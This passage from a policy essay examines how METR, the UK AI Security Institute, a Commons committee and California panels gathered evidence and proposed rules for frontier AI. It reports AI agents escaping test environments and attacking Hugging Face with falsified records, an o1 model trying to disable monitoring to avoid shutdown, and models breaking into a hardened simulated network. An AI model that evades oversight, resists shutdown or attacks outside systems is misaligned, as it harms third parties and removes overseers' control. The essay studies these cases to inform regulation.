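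METR saw the scores of those internal models. Its staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI, then published their findings in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

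The main measurement used an index of model capability that Anthropic had adapted from one by the research group Epoch AI. METR compared how fast Anthropic's scores had risen since October 2025 with the earlier rate. The ratio was 1.9, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though it would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the acceleration.

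Staff gave much higher figures for their own work. In informal polls and interviews, users of the most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. They may be right about their own tasks, but the company's models were not improving 12 times as fast. A panel that heard only from enthusiastic engineers could greatly overestimate the speedup.

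A panel that read only Anthropic's published account could have made the opposite mistake. The company's public risk report in August put the speed-up from AI at less than double. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two but the company considered a figure above two plausible. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold.

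Outsiders can still catch bad reasoning in a developer's report. In May, METR (2026) had concluded that an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because a staff survey was too small and its questions too coarse. Any careful reader who sees a survey's design can make that kind of criticism. But readers could not have discovered the doubts that Anthropic left out of the public version in August by reading it carefully.

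The November assessment has a serious weakness of its own, because Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information and removed more than half of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but said that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. The second reason is a good one if acceleration is dangerous, but withholding the details also helps Anthropic compete with those developers.

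METR acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgement much more than would be ideal. An outside panel should therefore treat the finding as testimony from a well-informed witness, and consider METR's independence and incentives. METR is funded by donations and accepts no fees, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, but it accepts free use of the companies' models and can do this work only where a company lets it in. Anthropic was also about to sell shares to the public, and investors might be pleased to hear that its models were improving quickly. However, METR's conclusion is more believable because its team had not expected to find much acceleration and reported its internal disagreements.

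### What the AI Security Institute learned by testing

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, spent five months building a simulated company network called Zero Energy. An American security firm helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its design. Unlike earlier test networks, it had no planted route for an attacker. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the institute predicted no model released in 2026 would get through.

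Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the target systems in all 12 of its runs. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all 11 runs that it finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168. Luck is unlikely to explain its results, because a model that succeeded less than about 78 per cent of the time would have less than a one in 20 chance of 12 successes in a row.

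The result is harder to interpret outside the simulation. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists the institute's caveats. OpenAI's safeguards against misuse were off, no person or AI was defending the network, and the attacker's goal was narrow. The network was small and, unlike most companies' networks, used no cloud services. A set-up mistake also gave the models more initial access than the institute intended. All of this could make the models look more dangerous than they would be against a real company. However, the institute also thinks better tools, a bigger budget or a human guide could have improved their results.

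The National Cyber Security Centre called the test result a significant step up and told organisations to reassess their risks, but said the test did not prove that AI could reliably break into any well-defended organisation. A panel now has good grounds to recommend that developers test for this ability before release, and it can see which conditions such a rule would have to specify, including where the model starts and whether anyone is defending the network. It doesn't yet have grounds to say how much damage a criminal could do with the public version of the model.

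The result also shows that pooling expert opinion would have helped little here, because the people who built the network knew it best and were still wrong about how long it would last.

### What MPs could learn from witnesses

The 11 MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee had no comparable access when they wrote *Guardrails for growth* (November 2026). They worked from hearings, written submissions and published sources. The report notes that most of the leading developers are based in the United States and China, beyond the reach of British law.

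Developers told the committee that they would not release unsafe models. The hearings supported the UN panel's finding that companies set their own safety thresholds, and showed that the thresholds differ between companies, according to Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*. Former employees described commercial pressure, restrictive contracts and financial reasons to keep quiet. The committee also heard that independent evaluators have no guaranteed access to models.

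Former employees who choose to testify are not a representative sample, so the MPs could not tell from their testimony how common it is for staff to suppress concerns. But learning that some contracts discourage people from speaking was enough reason to recommend protecting whistleblowers.

The committee identified ten gaps in British safeguards. Lawmakers could use public evidence to draft most of a rule for some of these gaps, but for others they would need evidence from tests or from inside companies.

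| Gap | What lawmakers would need to write a detailed rule |
|---|---|
| No definition of acceptable harms and risk thresholds | A political decision, plus tests that measure the risks |
| No statutory power to access models | Existing law and the powers of other regulators |
| No independent verification of safety claims | Experience of auditing elsewhere, plus tests to show what is worth checking |
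| Weak controls on internal use, training and containment | Company records and investigations |
| No required safety evidence before release | Tests, to decide what evidence is good enough |
| No mandatory incident reporting | Experience in other industries |
| No power to restrict or halt deployment | Existing law, plus tests to decide when to use the power |
| Weak safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse | Tests on models that anyone can download |
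| Inadequate liability and redress | Existing law |
| Weak protection for whistleblowers | Employment contracts and staff testimony |

To close the gaps, the committee asked for an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session and a new regulator separate from AISI. The regulator would be able to require independent checks of safety claims, pause risky training and testing, block a release or suspend a service. Ministers would use technical evidence from AISI to decide how much risk the public should accept. The committee also wanted a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, a set of digital rights, criminal penalties for misusing models and an international convention.

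The MPs wrote that AISI's work has so far depended on voluntary cooperation. This does not guarantee that the institute will see a model before its release or learn of an incident, or that anyone will act if its assessment differs from the company's. Computer Weekly's *Next UK government must be prepared to legislate on AI, say MPs* reports that in May 2024 the Commons science committee was already worried by press reports that some developers had not given the institute the access they had promised. ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* reports that in September 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights also objected to the institute's lack of statutory power.

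These complaints are easy to verify, since anyone can check whether a statute exists.

The government has taken only partial steps. On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for an international agreement under which independent experts could check how developers manage risks. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* adds that he asked companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help in evaluating their models, but companies can refuse both.

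### Rules that target the wrong risk

One objection to a report like the committee's is that people who have not seen inside the companies will write rules for the wrong risks. This has happened, or nearly happened, with several popular ideas, including rules that apply when a company releases a model to the public. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on a model that OpenAI had not released. Greenblatt estimates that the public model GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for only about 5 per cent of the activity, so a rule about releases would have missed nearly all of it.

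Computing thresholds like California's have a similar weakness. De Mooy (2026) argues in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that they work only as a first screen, because developers keep getting more ability from the same amount of computing, and a final stage of training that uses relatively little computing can change what a model can do.

A misdirected rule also does harm by reassuring people. If a regulator certifies that a model has passed its release tests, the public may reasonably assume that someone also monitors how the company uses the model before release.

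The Commons committee avoided this mistake. Its members had seen no internal records, but they wanted safeguards to apply during development as well as after release. They knew about the summer's incidents from company disclosures and investigators' accounts. METR had also argued publicly in January 2025 that models can be dangerous before release, so even a panel that sat before the attack could have read about this risk. Outsiders can learn which risks deserve attention, as long as someone with access has already investigated and published the findings.

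Panels can't set technical requirements on that basis. The MPs could say that developers should contain their agents, but they had no basis for choosing between two methods of containment or for saying how often one may fail. Greenblatt and his colleagues couldn't have told them either, because OpenAI's safeguards were outside the scope of the investigation.

### Rules that produce the missing evidence

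Panels can also recommend that developers produce the evidence that panels lack. METR has proposed that companies keep systematic logs of agents' misbehaviour and investigate the worst cases in depth. According to The Decoder, independent researchers would ideally conduct these investigations or at least review them. A panel can recommend keeping the logs without knowing what they will contain. If they contain little of interest, the government can relax the requirement, though some money and staff time will have been lost.

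Supporters of this approach add that waiting for proof favours inaction. This argument is persuasive when the companies facing regulation hold the proof. If a government won't act until it has a developer's internal evidence, the developer can postpone the rules by sharing less. Delay may also matter more than it used to. METR found no bottleneck likely to stop Anthropic's progress in the next 12 months, though it wasn't confident of this. If the pace of progress has really doubled, models will advance as much during a one-year wait as they once did in two years.

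Companies have given outside evaluators substantial access without any law requiring it, but a company that volunteers access can also set the terms. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. OpenAI agreed to six days and one week's data, and Anthropic decided what readers could see. Unlike Kemeny's lawyers, METR had no power to demand every document from either company.

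A duty to produce evidence has problems too. Someone must define what counts as an incident, and a definition that covers only harm to outsiders would miss an agent that tried to escape and failed. The committee's call for companies to report near misses addresses much of this problem. Someone must also review the evidence. METR needed two and a half people for 11 weeks to study one question at one company. The US government's AI testing body gets only about $10 million a year, an eighth of AISI's budget, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*. Thieves can also target outside evaluators. METR had two security incidents in 2026, although it believes the attackers reached no sensitive information.

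Companies may also be less frank with a body that can shut them down. In aviation, confidential reports therefore go to NASA, and punishment is left to the regulator. The Commons committee's plan to keep AISI separate from the new regulator could bring only some of this benefit, because AISI would still supply technical evidence for the limits the regulator enforces.

A panel without evidence from inside AI developers can sensibly recommend incident reports, preserved records, access for independent testers and protection for whistleblowers. It should not choose the failure rate that a safeguard must achieve or the test score at which training must stop. Public evidence is enough for Parliament to create a power to halt training, but a regulator would need inside evidence to use it well. The argument against waiting is weaker for rules that are expensive or hard to reverse. It gives a government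 reason to start collecting evidence now, but it doesn't make a guessed threshold more likely to be right.

### Tests that only the government sees

Evidence helps an outside panel only if the panel can see it. In Executive Order 14409, issued in June 2026, President Donald Trump told a group led by the National Security Agency to design a system for reviewing models before release. Developers can volunteer to give the government access for up to 30 days. According to De Mooy, an AI policy consultant, nothing requires the group to publish what it does, and the White House has said that it will keep the framework secret. Days after the order, the administration reportedly told the government's AI testing centre to stop publishing its assessments of models.

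These reviewers may well learn things that no panel could, but outsiders can't tell how much weight to give their decisions. If a model emerges from review after 30 days, it may have done well on a demanding test or an easy one, or the reviewers may have found a problem and accepted it. De Mooy expects companies to be able to advertise that their models completed the review, which would give the public a reason for confidence that no outsider could examine. A bipartisan commission of the kind Baird proposes would also lack this information unless the government chose to brief it.

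AISI's December test would have been much less useful to outsiders under these rules. The institute disclosed the mistake in its set-up, the absence of defenders and the disabled safeguards, so readers could discount the result. If it had announced only that two models had broken into its hardest network, many people would have drawn a much more alarming conclusion. Without any announcement, companies would not have known to reassess their defences.

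Some secrecy is reasonable, since a full account of how a model broke into a network would help criminals do the same. De Mooy accepts this and points to export controls as a precedent. The American government has long published the technical thresholds at which those rules apply to a product, while keeping its assessment methods classified. She proposes that it do the same for AI by stating which abilities trigger a review. It would also publish yearly figures on the number of models reviewed, how long the reviews took and how they ended, and give a reason whenever it restricted a model. A panel could use those figures to find out whether the review had ever stopped a model, but not to judge whether any particular model was safe.

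## What did California's two frontier AI panels produce?

California has debated its AI rules largely in public, while the federal government reviews AI models in private. The Governor of California (2025) counted 32 of the world's top 50 AI companies in the state. Governor Gavin Newsom has twice asked outside experts how to regulate the companies that build the most capable models. A working group spent nine months on the question and published its principles in June 2025. In September 2026 Newsom named four advisers to help a state agency answer the same question in less than two months. The agency proposed letting officials order an AI model shut down.

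### A veto and a working group

In 2024 California's legislature passed *SB 1047*, a bill by Senator Scott Wiener. It would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and, from 2026, required them to hire an outside auditor every year. It would also have required developers to build a "kill switch" and made them more clearly liable for harm, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). Several of the largest developers fiercely opposed the bill.

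Newsom vetoed the bill that September. He called it "well-intentioned" but not the best way to protect the public, according to TIME's *California AI Policy Report Warns of ‘Irreversible Harms’*. He also asked three people to prepare a report on suitable guardrails: Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford; Jennifer Tour Chayes, the dean of computing at Berkeley; and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, the president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a research institute.

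The working group endorsed outside evaluation of AI models, which SB 1047 would have required, and declined to argue for or against any particular legislation. The bill's supporters had two reasons to be suspicious of the group beforehand. A governor who appoints experts right after a veto may simply want to put off a decision, and TIME describes Li as one of the bill's prominent opponents.

The report has 23 authors, including its lead writers, Rishi Bommasani of Stanford and Scott Singer of Carnegie. Fourteen worked at Stanford, and none listed an AI developer as an employer.

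### Published research and old cases

In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) drew on published research, developers' safety reports and the history of other industries, and described no experiments of their own. They defended a broad idea of evidence on the grounds that the science of testing AI is immature and that governments need not wait for harm to happen. They wrote that nobody has to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do great damage. Physicists can make that prediction because they have a well-tested theory of nuclear explosions, but nobody has a comparable theory of what a more capable AI model will do.

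The working group relied mainly on the international AI safety report, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, to describe the state of the technology. Four of the working group's authors had also contributed to that report, and Bengio reviewed the California draft, so where the two reports agree, they don't count as two independent opinions.

Much of the newer evidence of danger came from the companies. OpenAI wrote that its models were on the cusp of being able to help novices create known biological threats. Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro passed an early warning threshold for cyberattacks, and Anthropic added safeguards to a model because it could not rule out needing them. These admissions deserve some weight because a company might prefer to play down such dangers, but the working group was reading summaries of tests it had not seen.

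Three historical cases supplied most of its policy lessons:

- **The internet.** Early engineers designed it for a small, trusted community. In 1988 a student's program spread out of control and compromised 5 to 10 per cent of connected machines within a day, but the underlying weaknesses remained as the network became commercial.
- **Tobacco.** Manufacturers' own research confirmed that smoking was harmful while they publicly emphasised doubt. The first federal rule, in 1966, required only a one-line warning on each packet.
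- **Energy.** Researchers at ExxonMobil modelled global warming with 63 to 83 per cent accuracy, while the company publicly called such projections uncertain or speculative.

The working group concluded from these cases that governments should act early, make companies disclose what they know and have outsiders check it. It added short accounts of pesticide rules, building codes and seat belts to show that an industry can prosper under regulation.

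Early rules would probably have helped in all three main cases. However, Bommasani and colleagues deliberately looked for moments when regulation could have changed the outcome, and they gave no comparable attention to technologies that governments regulated too soon or too heavily. The cases therefore can't show how often early regulation is a mistake. But they are enough to support a duty to disclose, because they show that a company can know about a danger long before the public does.

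### Comments on the draft

The working group published a draft on 18 March 2025. According to KALW's *California proposes recommendations for AI legislation* (2025), the draft asked lawmakers to consider requiring companies to disclose risks, setting up independent evaluation and protecting whistleblowers. It also asked them to assess whether a system is needed to inform the government of harmful models. The final report names 24 outside reviewers of the draft, including computer scientists, lawyers and Janet Napolitano, a former US homeland security secretary.

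Anyone could also comment through an online form. The working group received more than 60 submissions, and academics, companies and civil society groups each sent at least a quarter of them.

Some commenters objected that AI companies had been more open about safety than tobacco or oil companies ever were. The working group accepted that AI companies might have different motives, but kept the comparisons. Others complained that the draft did not define an "incident" or "harm", or doubted that California had the expertise to regulate AI. Commenters disagreed about whether the law should use computing power thresholds to decide which models it covers, though all of them acknowledged that such thresholds have significant flaws.

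Bommasani and colleagues listed the changes they made in response to comments, their own review and recent events. They added new evidence of risk, strengthened their criticism of computing thresholds and discussed whistleblowers who are not employees. But they summarised the comments without naming the commenters or explaining which criticisms they rejected and why, so readers cannot tell whether companies had more influence than other commenters. The final report still did not precisely define a reportable incident.

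### From eight principles to SB 53

Newsom signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, on 29 September 2025, a year after his veto. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 53* (2025), says the bill "seeks to implement the report's recommendations". One of the law's opening findings credits the working group with "sound principles". The table traces each of the eight principles through the text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025).

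| The working group's principle | What SB 53 did with it |
|---|---|
| 1. Balance AI's benefits against its material risks | Repeats it almost word for word in the findings; puts heavier duties on large developers |
| 2. Use many kinds of evidence, not only observed harm | Has no matching finding; makes a state department review new evidence yearly, but only to advise on definitions |
| 3. Take care over early design choices, which are hard to undo | Has no matching finding or specific duty |
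| 4. Use industry's expertise and reward good safety practice | Repeats it in the findings; lets large developers write their own safety frameworks |
| 5. Increase transparency | Repeats part of it in the findings; requires a public report with each new model |
| 6. Protect whistleblowers, support third-party evaluation and share information with the public | Leaves third-party evaluation out of the finding and makes it optional |
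| 7. Collect reports of adverse events | Repeats it in the findings; makes developers report critical incidents and lets the public report them |
| 8. Choose thresholds that fit the policy's goal and keep them up to date | Has no matching finding; uses computing power and revenue, with yearly advice on whether to change them |

The omission under principle 6 was deliberate. An earlier version of the bill required independent audits starting in 2030, and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists their removal among the changes lawmakers made to satisfy opponents. Lawmakers also removed whistleblower protections for contractors, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and raised the revenue threshold for heavier duties from $100 million to $500 million.

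The working group summed up its approach as "trust but verify", but lawmakers removed most of the verification. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) pointed out that the state would have to rely on news reports, whistleblowers' tips and the attorney general's suspicions to find out whether a company was complying. SB 53 does require a large developer to disclose how far outside evaluators were involved in assessing a new model, which may embarrass a company that used none. It also bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith.

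Lawmakers followed the working group's advice on incident reports more closely. Bommasani and colleagues had recommended starting with a tightly defined set of harms and combining compulsory reports from developers with voluntary ones from users. Broad definitions in other industries had produced large numbers of useless reports. SB 53 adopted both recommendations, and its final version limited some categories of incident to those that cause actual harm.

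Ten months later, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Nobody was killed or injured, and CalMatters reports that the law's definition was too strict to cover such attacks. One category in the law requires no injury and covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A lawyer could argue that the agents' falsified records qualified, but investigators found that the agents rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people.

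The working group's advice to start with a narrow definition was reasonable, but lawmakers left out its suggestion to let agencies widen the definition as they learned from early reports. The Assembly committee's summary of the bill lists no such power, so California would probably need a new law to cover incidents like the attack on Hugging Face.

The working group's advice on thresholds was loose enough to support several different laws. The group warned against relying on computing power alone, and SB 53 adds a revenue test. It also cautioned against ordinary measures of company size, because a small company can build an influential model, as the Chinese developer DeepSeek had shown. But it accepted that a revenue threshold could make sense if the aim was to protect start-ups, which is one of the legislature's stated aims.

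The wording of the findings proves that SB 53's drafters used the report, but not that the law's duties came from it. SB 1047 had already included safety protocols, and leading developers were publishing safety frameworks voluntarily. The working group may have mattered more for giving a governor who had vetoed one bill a respectable basis for signing another. This fits well with Tama's finding that political credibility drives a commission's influence. The Senate passed SB 53 by 37 votes to 0 and Anthropic supported it, although two technology industry groups opposed it and three business groups wanted further amendments.

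A year later, in September 2026, Newsom signed two bills on outside evaluation. SB 813 covers independent verification organisations, and AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors with standards for their independence. In *Inside Newsom's AI panel report*, from the office of State Sen. Jerry McNerney, SB 813's author had welcomed the working group's call for third-party assessments and said that two forthcoming bills incorporated it. Lawmakers can therefore leave a panel's recommendation out of one bill and still use it to argue for a later one.

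Some of the working group's members have since defended SB 53 as a way to generate evidence for later laws. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), whose lead writer was Singer and whose 13 authors also include Cuéllar, notes that the act inspired similar laws in New York and Illinois. But the report also calls on California to strengthen outside assessment, improve incident reporting and prepare for AI that automates AI research, so even people with a stake in the act's success don't think it is sufficient.

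### The September 2026 order

By September 2026 the political situation had changed. Agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had escaped from test environments and attacked outside websites and companies. An Anthropic researcher had resigned, warning that AI could kill everyone, and the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for a slowdown.

On 18 September Newsom ordered two state bodies, the Government Operations Agency and the Office of Emergency Services, to recommend changes to the law by 16 November. CalMatters reported that he wanted to know how to place external evaluators at AI companies, verify their safety frameworks, require a kill switch and widen incident reporting. SB 1047 had included outside audits and a shutdown requirement. The order did not itself require any company to install a kill switch, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study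 "kill switch" creation*.

Newsom had given the working group an open question, but in this order he already named the remedies he wanted to explore. The resulting report's support for them is therefore less informative. Alondra Nelson, one of the advisers, praised the order for addressing "not whether to govern AI, but how".

Newsom named Nelson and three others on 23 September. Governor of California's *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (2026) gives their backgrounds:

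- Jason Goldman was among the early product leaders at Google and Twitter, and later became the White House's first chief digital officer.
- Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, works on AI alignment and the design of legal and regulatory systems for AI. She had also reviewed the working group's draft in 2025.
- Alondra Nelson, a professor at the Institute for Advanced Study, had been acting director of the White House science office.
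- Rob Reich, a Stanford professor who studies the governance of science and technology, had advised the US AI Safety Institute.

These are strong qualifications for designing a licensing system or deciding what an official should be allowed to order, but they are less suited to judging whether a company could reliably stop a model that was copying itself. The governor's office said the group would consult leading technical researchers on AI safety.

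The agency's report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, is dated 16 November, 59 days after the order. Newsom presented it in Washington two days later. According to Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the Government Operations Agency developed the report in consultation with the four advisers and the Office of Emergency Services, though some news stories attribute it to the advisers. Their reputations therefore lend it credibility, but some of them might have written certain recommendations differently.

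The governor's office and journalists have described the report's recommendations in much more detail than the evidence behind them. The governor's office cites dozens of incidents in which models escaped from test environments. It also names the people the agency consulted, but neither the office nor journalists have made clear whether the public could comment before the report was final.

### What the agency proposed

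CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* and the podcast host Rob Wiblin's commentary *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* list the proposals most fully. Wiblin strongly supports the plan and calls it much stronger than anything a government had proposed before. The table compares the main proposals with SB 53.

| Subject | SB 53 | November 2026 proposal |
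|---|---|---|
| Safety standards | Each large developer writes its own | The state sets minimum standards |
| Outside checks | Developers disclose whether they used any | State-licensed verifiers check companies from training to deployment |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | 48 hours for most reports |
| Incidents covered | Mostly those that cause harm | Any loss of control, even if nobody is hurt |
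| Whistleblowers | Employees who handle serious risks | Contractors and former employees as well |
| Emergency shutdown | No state power | Companies test shutdown plans, and the state can order a shutdown |
| AI that does AI research | Confidential summaries of risks from internal use | Quarterly reports on computing power, and a state power to impose a cap |

The verifiers would have full access to the people and information they needed, and would give the state their unredacted findings. Heavy redactions weakened METR's assessment of Anthropic. Under the proposal, the public might still see a redacted version, but a government office would know what was missing.

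The state could revoke the licence of a verifier that lost its independence or technical skill. CalMatters also reports a suggestion that officials, not the companies, should choose each company's verifier. Rif Saurous, a METR employee, had told a state Senate hearing in October that evaluators feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies. If the state made the assignments, a verifier would have less reason to worry about losing work over a harsh report.

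Companies would have to prove that they were complying. If a company failed to, a court could stop it from developing models further until it did. Under SB 53, by contrast, the state has to discover a violation before it can act.

The most unusual proposal concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors. Companies would report every quarter how they divide their computing power, including the share used by AI systems doing AI research. If the state judged the risk unacceptable, it could limit that share. METR's evidence that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research is a good reason to collect these figures, but officials can't determine from it what the limit should be.

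Wiblin points out that the law would need to define AI research so that companies could not escape the limit by relabelling their work. This could be difficult. An AI agent that fixes a fault in a company's data software may be doing routine maintenance, but if that software prepares training data, the repair also speeds up development of the next model.

Supporters describe the proposals differently. A policy director at LawAI, a legal research organisation, said that the report includes a ban on recursive self-improvement, while the governor's office describes a power to cap it, which would have no effect until an official decided to use it. The governor's office also announced standards for "all AI developers", although Wiblin says they would apply to large frontier companies. The report may be clearer than these summaries, but legislators will have to settle both points.

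### Whether anyone could shut a model down

The state could use its shutdown power in emergencies when a company was not already acting. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, citing the Turkish agency Anadolu, reports that officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control. Their order would take effect at once, but the company could challenge it in court and ask a judge to suspend it. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and lift the order once the danger had passed. The Office of Emergency Services would then investigate what happened.

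These conditions address the legal question of how to let the state act quickly without giving it unlimited power, but not the technical question of whether a shutdown would work. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom arrives in D.C. with an AI plan* (2026), the 85-page report discusses the feasibility of a kill switch, but published accounts do not establish whether anyone attempted a trial shutdown.

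A developer can normally stop a model by turning off the computers that run it. Stopping it is much harder if the model resists, has copied itself elsewhere, or if an outsider has taken over the shutdown controls. Under the proposal, each developer would have to test its shutdown plan against these threats and have an independent evaluator check the result.

There was already some evidence that models might resist. Bommasani and colleagues cited an OpenAI test in which the o1 model tried to disable monitoring 5 per cent of the time when it believed that it was being monitored and that pursuing its goal would get it shut down. The test used an artificial situation and a model that is now old, so the figure is weak evidence about current systems. But the result is a good reason to test a shutdown plan against a model that does not cooperate.

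The agency could recommend that every developer demonstrate a shutdown method without knowing which method works best. But a successful demonstration would cover only the machines the company controls. An order to a developer in San Francisco cannot stop a stolen copy abroad or a model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

### Support and objections

Xavier Becerra, who becomes governor in January 2027, has promised to work quickly with the legislature. *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (Newsroom America, 2026) quotes him as saying that companies "do not get to grade their own safety". But Wiblin noticed that Becerra welcomed the proposals for standards, verification, incident reporting and shutdown authority and did not mention the cap on AI research. The cap may be the first proposal to be dropped, as audits were from SB 53.

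Several AI safety groups also praised the report, including Secure AI Project, a sponsor of SB 53, and AVERI, which works on outside auditing of AI companies. AVERI also urged Newsom to call a special legislative session. Newsroom America compiled these reactions from the governor's press releases, so they show who supported the plan but not how expert opinion was divided.

Anthropic said it was encouraged that the report moved the debate forward on issues such as independent evaluation, but its statement did not endorse the shutdown power or the cap. Wiblin notes that the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have called for outside evaluators inside every frontier company, so independent evaluation may meet less resistance than it did in 2025. Other parts of the industry could be harder to persuade, since the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed even the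 narrowed SB 53.

Another complaint is that the report leaves too much out. CalMatters observes that it covers only catastrophic risk, not discrimination, lost jobs or harm to children. The report's co-authors reply that once auditors can test for catastrophic risks, testing for other harms will be easier. This may be true of dangerous advice to children, which a tester can provoke and count, but testing a model won't reveal much about lost jobs.

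Wiblin supports the plan but raises the most serious practical difficulties. Companies could claim that the rules violate free speech, reach beyond California's borders or allow a shutdown without due process. There are too few qualified evaluators to audit every developer in depth, and the state agencies would need money and staff.

Timing is also a problem. An ordinary law that California passes in 2027 would take effect in January 2028. An urgency law takes effect as soon as the governor signs it, but needs two-thirds of both houses. A law passed in a special session needs only a simple majority and would take effect about three months after the session ends. Wiblin fears that full recursive self-improvement could begin as early as the summer of 2027. If that forecast is even roughly right, using a faster route matters more than some of the law's details.

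Wiener, who wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53, will not be in Sacramento to help because he has won a seat in Congress. He has pledged to introduce AI safety legislation there.

### Nine months or 59 days

| | Working group, 2024–25 | Agency and advisers, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Time | About nine months | 59 days |
| People | 23 authors and 24 named reviewers | Two state bodies and four named advisers |
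| Method | Published research and historical cases | Consultation with experts and emergency officials after a series of incidents |
| Openness | Public draft, with a summary of comments and changes | Public final report |
| Precision | Eight principles and no position on any bill | Deadlines, powers and duties, with some limits and definitions left open |

The working group took 91 days to turn its public draft into a final report, a month longer than the agency had for all of its work. The group also left a clearer record of how it reached its conclusions. Readers can check its sources, dispute its choice of historical cases and see how it described the criticism it received.

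The working group's process was slower and more open than the agency's, but its advice was vaguer, partly because it chose not to judge particular bills. That choice kept it out of the dispute over SB 1047 but also left lawmakers free to adopt its language without the outside checks it called for. The agency answered a narrower request after a summer of attacks by AI agents, when politicians wanted proposals they could turn into law.

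The agency also had much more to build on. By autumn 2026, California had the working group's report, a year of experience with SB 53 and two new laws on auditors. A state without similar groundwork might not be able to produce an equally detailed plan in 59 days.

The extra precision also didn't always come from better evidence. Investigators learned a lot about the attack on Hugging Face, but nothing they found shows that 48 hours is a better deadline than 72. The agency had to choose a number, much as Warnock's committee did with 14 days. The choice is easy to defend because changing a deadline takes little effort and companies can send corrections later. A cap on AI research would need stronger evidence, because a badly chosen one could hold up useful work or fail to prevent the danger.

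### Cuéllar's move to Anthropic

Cuéllar, by then Anthropic's chief global affairs officer, gave the company's statement welcoming the agency's report in November 2026. *Trust but Verify*, published eight days earlier, listed him as an author, with a note that he had done the work at Carnegie and was now at Anthropic.

His new job doesn't show that Anthropic influenced the 2025 report. He was still president of Carnegie when it appeared, and he co-wrote it with 22 other people. The report cited tobacco and oil companies as warnings about businesses that withhold evidence of danger, and it called for outside checks that would apply to Anthropic and its competitors.

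These facts cannot rule out that someone who hoped to work for a developer one day softened a sentence without being asked. The published record does not show who changed what in the drafts, and the report says only that contributions to the writing and editing varied. Outside review and public comment offer some protection, since they gave people with no such hopes a chance to object.

Others besides Cuéllar have moved. Ziosi and colleagues disclose that one of their advisers has joined OpenAI and that one co-author now works at California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports under SB 53. Developers and regulators are hiring from the same small group of experts. Cuéllar's statement is therefore better counted as Anthropic's opinion than as an independent endorsement of the November report, even though he helped write the principles on which California's law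 relies.

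## Who should sit on an AI panel?

Developers, regulators and expert panels all recruit from the same small group of people who understand frontier AI. Few people both know how the models work and have nothing to gain from the panel's conclusions, so most panels mix AI researchers, scholars of law and policy, industry executives and, occasionally, members of the public.

### Four kinds of member

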